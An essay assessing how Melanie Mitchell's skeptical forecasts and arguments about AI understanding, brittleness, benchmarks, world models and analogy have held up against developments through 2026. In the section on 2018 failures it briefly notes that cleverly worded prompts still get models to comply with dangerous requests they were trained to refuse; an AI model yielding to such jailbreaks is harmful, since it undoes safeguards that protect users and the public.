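# Melanie Mitchell's skepticism about AI, 2019 to 2025, and how it has held up

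## What Mitchell predicted about progress toward human-level AI

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist who studies how people and machines form concepts and make analogies. For her doctorate, which she finished in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, she worked on Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles about strings of letters. By 2021 she was Davis Professor of Complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and a professor of computer science at Portland State University, according to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report from a project she directed. Her 2019 book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, grew out of a meeting at Google about five years earlier. She described the meeting that year to the physicist Sean Carroll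 in the Mindscape podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*. Hofstadter told Google's engineers that AI terrified him, and the engineers seemed sure that human-level AI was getting close. Mitchell didn't share his terror or their confidence.

Most of the systems Mitchell has judged use deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks (programs loosely inspired by brain cells) on large amounts of data. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and then usually gets further training to follow instructions. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early LLM that could write fluent paragraphs, in 2020, and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which is an LLM trained further to write out long intermediate steps before it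 answers. Mitchell made her main forecasts between 2018 and 2021, when GPT-3 was the most advanced of these models available. In 2021 she explained on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 036*) that by "AI" she meant what the field's founders had meant, machines that can do the things that define intelligence in people. That is close to the broad sense of human-level AI, a system that matches people across the range of mental tasks.

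### The 2018 essay and other people's dates

Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, argued that anyone forecasting human-level AI within a few years was underestimating the difficulty. The New York Times first published the essay on 5 November 2018, and the journal *Information* reprinted it the following February. The title borrows a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning", the gap between processing inputs and understanding them as people do. Deep-learning systems made mistakes that no person would make, which Mitchell took as a sign that they did not understand the situations in front of them. She held that people understand such situations because they have common-sense knowledge and can abstract and make analogies, and that decades of research had made little progress in giving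 machines this knowledge or these abilities.

She picked out two such forecasts, both made by other people, and wrote that she was "certain" they would fall short. One came from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had predicted in 2008 that the world would pass human-level AI in the mid-2020s. That window is now closing. Under the broad definition, which covers the whole range of mental tasks, including open-ended jobs and driving through roadworks, he missed, though by less than Mitchell's tone suggested. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person needs. It calls this the time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling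 about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Someone who defined human-level AI more narrowly, as outdoing a typical person at most written, checkable work, could score Legg's forecast as a hit.

The other forecast came from Mark Zuckerberg, and it was a corporate goal more than a prediction. In 2015 he wanted Facebook to get better than human level within five to ten years at "vision, hearing, language, general cognition", so the goal fell due between 2020 and 2025. Its four parts deserve separate verdicts:

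- **Language.** If "better than human" means writing, translating and answering questions across more subjects than any one person could, LLMs were there by 2025, and Mitchell's certainty was misplaced. If it means grasping the words as a person does, the dispute over the barrier of meaning starts again.
- **Vision and hearing.** Mitchell told Carroll in 2019 that deep learning had already made speech transcription and, to some extent, object recognition very successful. But naming the objects in a photograph is a small part of seeing, and transcribing a sentence is a small part of hearing. Neither sense gets a clean verdict.
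- **General cognition.** This failed. An hour of software work at even odds, METR's figure for March 2025, is a long way from better than human in general.

Zuckerberg's goal required all four, so a single miss makes Mitchell right about the goal as a whole. She was also right about Legg. She deserves only modest credit, because she held the majority view. She later cited surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2060.

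### Bigger networks, and the bet on understanding minds

Her claims about method were riskier. In the 2018 essay, she made the cautious claim that deeper networks and larger datasets "alone" would probably not break the barrier. She also made the bolder claim that progress would "likely require a step backward for the field", away from ever bigger networks and data collections and toward the scientific study of intelligence.

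In late 2019, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell*, Fridman asked Mitchell whether people could create intelligence without understanding their own minds. She said that if she had to bet, she would say no, "at least to some significant extent". But she called it a big open question and said she could be wrong, since brute force with big data and huge networks had already gone further than she would have expected. She also bet that a machine could not learn to divide the world into the relevant concepts from raw data alone, without something innate to start from.

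The field did not step backward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, described how developers train current models. They first pretrain a network on text, then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Neither stage requires a theory of the human mind. In July 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked Mitchell what had surprised her most. She said it was that AI could get this far just by training on huge amounts of human-generated language and images, adding, "I never would've dreamed it." She also said that the early plan of programming human psychology into machines had been less successful than learning from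 data.

In 2019, Mitchell seemed to be betting on more than the definition of intelligence, because she expected the methods of the day to run into "fundamental limits". A defender could fairly say that the bet is still open, since it concerned intelligence and she does not think current systems have the human kind. But if she could not lose however capable the systems became, the bet would be only about definitions.

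Her cautious claim has held up much better, because "scale alone" is a poor description of what worked. The usual measure of the first stage of training is pretraining loss, which reflects how well the raw model predicts text (lower is better). Models with about the same loss can differ in ability, so scaling up that stage does not explain all the progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 with nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137, while the reasoning model o3, which had more training after pretraining, scored 149 with a loss of about 0.902. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026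 models with less computation than outsiders had estimated, although he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Mitchell was right that size would not be enough, but wrong about where the other advances would come from. They came from within machine learning, mostly from reinforcement learning and better engineering, and very little came from cognitive science. She was right that machines would have to learn from unlabelled data, which is how LLM pretraining works. In the Fridman interview, she agreed with the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun on this and that learning from human-labelled examples was a dead end, but added that learning from unlabelled data would be harder than people thought.

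The recipe has also affected where progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning has a clear reward. Epoch AI warned that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up in the same way.

### Her own timelines

Mitchell has been more willing to doubt other people's dates for human-level AI than to offer her own. She gave her clearest estimate in her 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when Fridman asked how many years it would take to create human-level or superhuman intelligence. He conceded that the question was unfair, and she answered, "Okay, I'll say more than a hundred years." She told him that she had quoted someone in her book who put human-level intelligence a hundred Nobel Prizes away, and she liked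 that measure because it counts the discoveries still to be made. She described the expectation of superintelligent AI within 30 years as an "extreme view" that most people in the field rejected. The same year, she told Carroll that imminent human-level AI was "very unlikely".

Mitchell's forecast of more than a century cannot be refuted by 2026, but it is now far from informed opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a demanding milestone: AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Those answers assume that the milestone arrives this century, which excludes the outcomes that would support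 Mitchell, so the comparison somewhat favours the optimists. Even so, 2050 is only 31 years after her 2019 interview, in which she predicted more than a hundred.

Mitchell doubted short timelines mainly because earlier predictions had failed. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives several examples. In 1958 the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, to walk, talk and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and a year later Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Funding and enthusiasm rose with such promises and collapsed when they failed, a cycle of AI "springs" and "winters". In 2021 Mitchell thought the cycle was likely to continue, but no winter has come since.

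Mitchell herself told Carroll the futurist Ray Kurzweil's standard reply to this kind of induction, which is that someone in the middle of an exponential curve does not notice that it is about to get steep. Carroll answered that most curves that start out exponential flatten off. Neither side had a good measurement in 2019. METR's doubling time now provides one, and for software work it supports Kurzweil's view so far.

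### The four fallacies

Mitchell spends the rest of the 2021 chapter explaining why experts keep making the same mistake. She blames four fallacies, or five in the version of the talk that the workshop report summarised. Some have held up much better than others.

Mitchell warned against what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, which is treating success at one task as progress toward general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing. Mitchell's examples were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. The logic is sound, and the first two examples hold up because neither machine led to anything general. But GPT-3 did, since each of its successors can write code, translate and work on open mathematics problems. In 2026, Strogatz reminded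 Mitchell that she had once said machines could not transfer their skill to areas outside their training. She replied that she had been talking about a program built for one Atari game, and that models trained on everything "don't have to transfer anything" in some sense.

By then she had shifted her argument from tasks to jobs, telling Quanta Magazine that a system that can do each task in a job cannot necessarily do the whole job. Her example was a 2016 prediction by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI would replace radiologists within about five years; ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists.

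Mitchell argued that the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" gets the difficulty backwards for machines, and this observation has held up best. People underrate the work that goes into seeing, moving and reading a social situation because they are unaware of it. Chess and mathematics feel hard to people but have proved more tractable for computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same point in the 1980s. Recent results in mathematics fit it well. In 2026 an AI system solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question from Paul Erdős, by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell repeated the point that July. Conversation is an exception. Mitchell included it in her 2021 list of things that are effortless for people and hardest for machines, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If a task can be reclassified once machines manage it,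 the observation describes past progress better than it predicts what comes next.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for labels that presuppose what a programmer ought to prove. A researcher who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, so McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell extended the complaint to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items used to compare systems. After machines beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headline writers announced that machines understood language better than people. She conceded to Rutt that this was not quite a fallacy. Her complaint is sound advice about wording, and no later result could overturn it. But it doesn't help anyone estimate how capable a system is, and a forecaster can also go wrong by underrating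 a machine with a modest name.

Mitchell told The Jim Rutt Show that the claim that drew the most hostile mail was that intelligence is not all in the brain. Drawing on research into embodied cognition, she argued that human concepts grow out of having a body, and that AI researchers were wrong to assume they could reach human-level intelligence by matching the brain's computing power with the right software. Critics pointed to Stephen Hawking, who did first-rate physics while almost completely paralysed. She thought this objection specious, with some reason, since Hawking had a body and an ordinary childhood before his illness. LLMs are a harder case for her because they do advanced mathematics without bodies, and a theory she cited to Strogatz holds that mathematical ideas come from bodily metaphor. She could answer that the models get their grounding from text written by people with bodies.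 That answer would preserve the theory as an account of human concepts but greatly weaken it as a forecast about machines. She was more careful with Carroll than in the chapter, saying that human-like intelligence needs a body but declining to say whether intelligence in general does.

### Driverless cars

Mitchell opened the 2021 chapter with a forecast that had just failed. Journalists, car makers and Elon Musk had predicted self-driving cars by 2020, ten million of them according to one 2016 headline, but the cars had not arrived. She attributed this to the "long tail" of endless rare situations that a car's training never covered and that it cannot handle without common sense.

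In the Fridman interview, she had also made what is probably her best prediction, that the meaning of "self-driving" would narrow instead. Companies would run the cars in certain areas equipped with the sensors and maps they needed, where they would do "just fine" without full common sense. She expected the cars to eventually be safer than human drivers, which she called a low bar, but thought a car that could take a sleeping passenger anywhere was a very long way off.

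Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, now looks much like that description, except that the sensors are on the cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that the software keeps changing, so the past record may be a poor guide to today's cars. Pointing to the remote staff who step in when a car encounters a problem, he also said, "It is not autonomous driving."

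Self-driving cars also still struggle with the long tail of unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and in a separate incident one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The fixes it made after similar incidents in May had not kept its cars out of construction zones. Even before the pause, Waymo offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

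## Brittleness and the question of whether AI understands

Waymo's trouble with construction zones is an example of what AI researchers call brittleness, a failure caused by a change in the input that would not trouble a person. Brittleness was Mitchell's main evidence in 2018 that AI had not crossed the barrier of meaning. She argued that a system that understands a situation will cope with changes that don't affect the situation's meaning, and that deep-learning systems often fail to do so. She concluded that these systems do not understand, at least not as people do. The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of its two premises or show that the conclusion is weaker than it seems.

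### The failures of 2018

Mitchell supported the second premise with examples. Google Translate translated "pen" in "I put the pig in the pen" as *stylo*, the French word for a writing pen. When researchers pasted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, vision programs mislabelled other objects in the room. Programs that played video games at a superhuman level failed when someone changed the background colour or moved the paddle. In the Atari game Breakout, shifting the paddle vertically by a few pixels was enough, as she explained in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025). She inferred that the program had learned only patterns of pixels that happened to correlate with high scores, not what a paddle, a ball or a brick was.

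Current LLMs no longer make the translation error, because they use the rest of the sentence to work out that "pen" means an animal enclosure. Mitchell explained in the TLS (2025) that "bill" probably has one meaning if "beak" appears nearby and another if "plumber" does. Developers bypassed the paddle problem more than they solved it, since an LLM is not built for a single game. Progress on the elephant problem is harder to judge. The elephant confused programs built only to label objects, and a modern chatbot describing a living room correctly does not repeat that experiment. Mitchell's 2018 worry about deliberate attacks has held up best. As she pointed out in 2026, cleverly worded prompts still get models to comply with dangerous requests they were trained to refuse.

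She has also softened the premise that AI systems are brittle. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025), she called today's LLMs "clearly much less brittle" than earlier networks, though still brittle.

### Whether a failure shows a lack of understanding

The first premise is too strong, because people also use shortcuts, which are surface patterns that give right answers without the ability in question. A student can memorise a textbook solution and then fail on a slightly different problem. Mitchell accepts that people probably mix abstract models of the world with rules of thumb. The premise can therefore only be that people cope with irrelevant changes better than machines do. Testing this requires giving people and machines the same items, which many studies of brittleness don't do.

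A person or machine can also fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists separate competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they manage on a given task. Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months don't know that a hidden toy still exists, because they don't look for it under the cloth. Later researchers argued that the infants do know, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the search. Mitchell discusses this example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, along with a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. In that study, some small language models assigned probabilities to sentences in a way that reflected grammar, but did badly when asked to judge grammar. Mitchell adds that a system can also score well without the competence being tested.

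Other failures disappear as the technology changes. At a public event in spring 2025, Mitchell showed that ChatGPT could not draw a room without an elephant in it (a different elephant problem from the 2018 one). In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the transcript of her discussion with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, he explained that the chatbot passed the request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. Google and OpenAI had just released models that made images themselves and apparently did not have the problem. "I have to update my talk every three days now," Mitchell said. The failure came from how engineers had connected two programs, so it was poor evidence about understanding even before the new models came out.

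Some people dismiss such findings because AI improves so fast. Mitchell objects that "speculation about the future is used to reject current fact-based studies". This is a fair response to someone who only predicts that a failure will be fixed, but it doesn't apply once the failure has been fixed. Her better reply is that new failures of the same general kind keep turning up, a claim that needs evidence from current models.

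### Two camps

In 2022, Mitchell and her Santa Fe Institute colleague David Krakauer described the wider dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2023. One camp held that LLMs understand language to some degree, citing their fluent conversation and benchmark scores that often matched or beat people's. Some in this camp also argued that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which a network could learn from text.

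The other camp held that a model trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. An LLM can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. On this view, people who think an LLM has a mind have fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot that convinced users it understood them by filling in templates. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

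Mitchell and Krakauer leaned toward the skeptics. They tied human understanding to concepts, meaning compact mental models that include causes and that people can learn from little data. But they also suggested that statistical correlation on a vast scale might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. The brittleness argument's conclusion, that AI doesn't understand as people do, is therefore compatible with AI understanding in some other way, and it can be true without showing how capable a system is.

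The most distinctive idea on Mitchell's side comes from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that LLMs are cultural technologies, like libraries, that give people access to what others have written, and that intelligence is the wrong category for them. Mitchell used the idea in the TLS against the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who thinks LLMs have minds of a strange new sort. Summerfield proposes a "Duck Test": if something behaves like a duck, assume that it is one. Mitchell answered that the Eliza effect makes people poor judges of whether a machine thinks. She also objected that he treats doubts about today's LLMs as doubts about whether any machine could think.

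The library comparison explains the breadth of an LLM's knowledge, but it is weaker at explaining how an LLM uses that knowledge, since a library can't write a working program that isn't already in one of its books. In the letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer, treats understanding as a philosophical question because there is no agreed test for it. He is still comfortable saying that LLMs understand the world to some extent, because they build sufficiently complex models of it.

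### World models: one experiment for and one against

A world model is an internal representation of how things work that a system can use to predict and reason. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict the next word must learn one. He called text a "projection of the world" and said that predicting it well requires a grasp of the people and events behind it. In her February 2025 posts, Mitchell asked what kind of model this would be. She borrowed a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that runs from a table of memorised answers through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system) to a full simulator. Only the simulator can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. She knew of little evidence that LLMs had anything like it.

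The best evidence for world models came from a small network trained on the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million sequences of legal moves, written as codes such as E3. Without being given a description of the board, the network learned to produce legal next moves almost perfectly. The researchers then trained probes, which are separate programs that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple probes did badly, but more powerful ones were about 98% accurate. This didn't impress Mitchell, because a powerful probe might work out the board position itself from a list of moves stored in the network.

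Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, changed Mitchell's mind. He and his collaborators labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and simple probes reached 99.5% accuracy. When they altered the activity that encoded the board, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match, so the network was using that information. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

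The evidence against this view came in mid-2024 from students in a training programme that Nanda had created. They examined how the same network computed the state of the board and found a "bag of heuristics", or many narrow rules. One unit, for example, activated only when a player had just moved at A4 and discs already stood on B4 and C4. Some rules were unreliable and some contradicted each other, but together they almost always gave the right board. Mitchell compared them to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions well but gave no simple explanation of why they move. Such rules would be little help on a 10-by-10 board. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024) describes a similar finding about a model that gave near-perfect driving directions in New York without an accurate internal map of the city.

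On both the students' account and Nanda's, the network represents the board. The dispute is over whether it does so compactly enough to carry over to new situations. Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models because their memory and energy are limited, while a huge network has room for a huge number of special rules. If she is right, the difference would show mainly on unfamiliar problems. She told Benjamin Riley, in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), that she did not think LLMs yet had the world models needed to deal with novelty.

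### What benchmark scores leave out

Most claims about AI ability rest on benchmark scores, and Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, gave three reasons to distrust them:

- **Contaminated training data.** A model may have seen the questions, or close relatives of them, during training. GPT-4 did much better on coding problems published before its 2021 training cutoff than on later ones.
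- **Accuracy without robustness.** A business professor gave ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question. Mitchell wrote a new question about the same concept, and the answer was incoherent.
- **Right answers for wrong reasons.** A network that classified skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors more often photographed malignant lesions beside one.

The language model BERT is a clear example of the last problem. It scored close to humans on a test of reasoning about arguments, but words such as "not" helped give away the correct option. When researchers removed those clues, BERT's score fell to roughly what guessing would produce.

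These criticisms have aged well, and Narayanan shares them. He told Mitchell that a lawyer's job isn't answering bar exam questions all day, and he compared AI testing to the car industry before independent crash tests. But Mitchell's own exam experiment was weaker than her general case. One new question can refute a claim that ChatGPT is reliable, but it can't show how often ChatGPT fails. In the same column, she approvingly quoted researchers who warned against "drawing conclusions from anecdotal examples".

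### The kiwi problem

Apple published a much larger test of robustness in October 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 grade-school word problems from a popular benchmark and generated 50 new versions of each. In one variation, they added a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

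All 25 models scored lower with the added details, as this selection shows:

| Model | Correct without the added detail | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Mitchell used the kiwi problem in June 2026 and dated the finding to 2025, when the conference version appeared. But every model in the study was from 2024 or earlier.

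Whether newer models still fail depends on which details count as irrelevant. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers reran the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered problems, so they had Opus write new distracting details, 945 of them usable. Scores on this full set dropped much as they had in Apple's test. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 remove any detail that a reasonable reader might think mattered. On the remaining 117 problems, scores fell by no more than two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

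Some of the rejected details were clearly unfair. One stated that officials had reclassified three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would change the total. But the rerun relied on an AI model to decide what was ambiguous, a second AI auditor often disagreed with it, and the strict filter may have kept only the easiest distractions. Errors on the kiwi problem are also hard to excuse, since a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count. Neither team gave the problems to people, a comparison the first premise needs.

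Another part of the Apple study has held up less well. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that scores fell even when they changed only names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained four of the eight cases. The Apple study is still fair evidence that many models of 2024 were easy to distract, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

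### From a barrier to jagged intelligence

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Mitchell acknowledged AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with long-standing scientific problems. Her complaint was now that AI performs excellently on some problems but fails surprisingly on similar ones. An AI's skill at one task often doesn't predict its skill at related tasks, as it often does in people.

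She found support in Sutskever, who said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. This fits his earlier view, since a network could have a model of the world and still apply it badly to unfamiliar cases. His remark carries weight because he helped build these systems, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

In July 2026 she told Quanta Magazine that AI is often described as an "alien" intelligence because it learns and reasons so differently from people. She also doubted that there was a single thing called real understanding. A chatbot can write a coherent short story, she said, and then fail in odd ways when someone asks questions about it. She now thinks understanding has many dimensions, which is more plausible than a single barrier but weakens her original argument. If a system can understand along one dimension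 and not another, failing one test is weak evidence about the other dimensions.

Her answer to the uncertainty is better experiments. She set out six principles in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, her keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025:

1. Beware of the human tendency to see human qualities in machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments.
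3. Vary the test items to check robustness and generalization.
4. Investigate the mechanism behind the answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Analyse the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Her model for the second principle is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Experts endorsed him in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans was reading faces, since he failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Mitchell mostly applies such controls to inflated claims for AI, but they can also test skeptical claims. The LessWrong rerun was a control experiment of the sort she recommends, and it weakened a result she was still citing.

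### Mathematics as evidence

Mathematics is the strongest challenge to the brittleness argument. When Strogatz asked her about AI's solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, Mitchell agreed that combining two unexpected ideas into something that works is creative. She then compared the system to EURISKO, an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat. As she recalled, it produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She asked how many wrong paths the new system had taken, how it recognised the right one, and whether success in mathematics would spread to other fields or stay isolated, as Deep Blue's success at chess did.

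Stronger results followed within months. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. Inventing one goes beyond joining two known ideas, the achievement Mitchell had called creative in July.

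Two of her three complaints about benchmarks barely apply here. Training data cannot contain the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, and a valid proof cannot be right for the wrong reasons, because the proof is itself the reasoning. The EURISKO comparison is also weaker, because OpenAI released a version of the proof that the proof-checking program Lean can verify without human judgement. Mitchell's 2018 description of AI systems as relying on "shallow features" does not fit a system that can produce such a proof.

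Mitchell's point about robustness still holds, because a proof in one field does not show how the same system will handle a badly worded request in another. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because it has a vast written record to learn from. Mitchell told Strogatz that many scientific questions, even in physics, are too open-ended to have anything like a proof.

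## Analogy as the core of intelligence, and the tests of it

An AI system solved the unit distance problem by connecting two distant parts of mathematics. This looks a lot like analogy-making, which means seeing that two situations share a structure and applying knowledge from one to the other. Mitchell has worked on analogy since 1983, longer than on anything else in AI. Hofstadter called it the core of cognition. In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* (2020), Mitchell wrote that analogy may be the only "zero-shot" way people learn, meaning that they adapt what they know to a new situation without first studying solved examples, and mostly without noticing. If that is right, a machine that can't make analogies will fail in situations its training didn't cover.

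### Copycat

Hofstadter introduced a set of letter-string puzzles in the early 1980s to study analogy in a simple setting. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to? Most people say pqs, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer pqd also fits, under the rule "replace the last letter with d", but few people like it. The puzzles have no official answers, though people tend to prefer some answers to others.

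Copycat, the program Mitchell wrote for her doctorate, solved these puzzles by building an interpretation piece by piece. Many small routines, running in a partly random order, tentatively labeled one letter as the successor of another or several letters as a group. A network of concepts guided the search, and the program could swap related concepts such as "successor" and "predecessor". For the puzzle above, it represented the change as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor", matched the c in abc to the r in pqr, and answered pqs.

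The puzzle xyz is harder because z has no successor. Most people answer xya, treating the alphabet as a circle. Copycat had no concept of a circular alphabet. One of its answers was wyz, which treats xyz as a mirror image of abc and moves the first letter back instead of the last letter forward. Mitchell surveyed people and found that the program's preferences largely matched theirs. But she had hand-coded Copycat's concepts, and it worked only on letter strings.

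### The 2020 test of GPT-3

When Mitchell first tried the puzzles on GPT-3, it did badly because she had typed the strings without spaces. With spaces, GPT-3 began to get them right, and she joked on Twitter that "Copycat is toast". When others cited her tweets as evidence of humanlike thinking, she ran a more systematic test in August 2020, giving GPT-3 each prompt five times.

GPT-3 failed without a solved example. On one such puzzle, about groups of letters, it never replied with a letter string, and once it answered, "It's a trick question." After one solved example, it got a simple three-letter puzzle right all five times, but it needed three examples of different lengths before it could apply the same rule to a seven-letter string. It never found the pattern in puzzles where the lengths of the groups mattered (one letter, then two, then three). But it did well on some fairly abstract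 puzzles, such as extending s, st, stu to s, st, stuv.

Mitchell found GPT-3's performance "often impressive and surprising", but thought that its need for examples defeated the purpose of analogy, since it might just be copying patterns from them. GPT-3 took a statistical approach to language, and her intuition was that "something quite different is needed" for robust, humanlike analogy.

### GPT-3 against students

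The zero-shot failure lasted little more than two years. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. They gave it new letter-string puzzles without solved examples and compared it with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better on average, with odds of a correct answer about 1.8 times the students'. The kinds of puzzle the students found hard also tended to be hard for GPT-3.

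Webb and his colleagues also invented the digit matrix, a text version of a standard intelligence test. A simple one has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, and the solver fills in the 6. GPT-3 beat the average student on every type of matrix, though the best student got everything right. GPT-3 could not have memorised the matrices, because they were new.

### Changing the alphabet

Mitchell suspected that the models depended on the familiar form of the puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell used counterfactual tasks. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used that term for tasks that keep the reasoning the same but change a familiar convention, such as arithmetic in base 9. Lewis and Mitchell told people and models to use an alphabet in which some letters had moved.

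Suppose b and u swap places, so that the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs r, s, t, b, v. If efgh changes to efgi, what does qrst change to? The rule is still to replace the last letter with its successor. The answer would be qrsu in the ordinary alphabet, but here b follows t, so the answer is qrsb. Other versions moved up to 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols.

On the simplest puzzles, where the two strings differ only in their letters, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, GPT-3 got 49% and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did worse with the strange ones. The gap narrowed on harder puzzles because people struggled too. With three added complications, such as reversed order or extra letters, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got about 20%.

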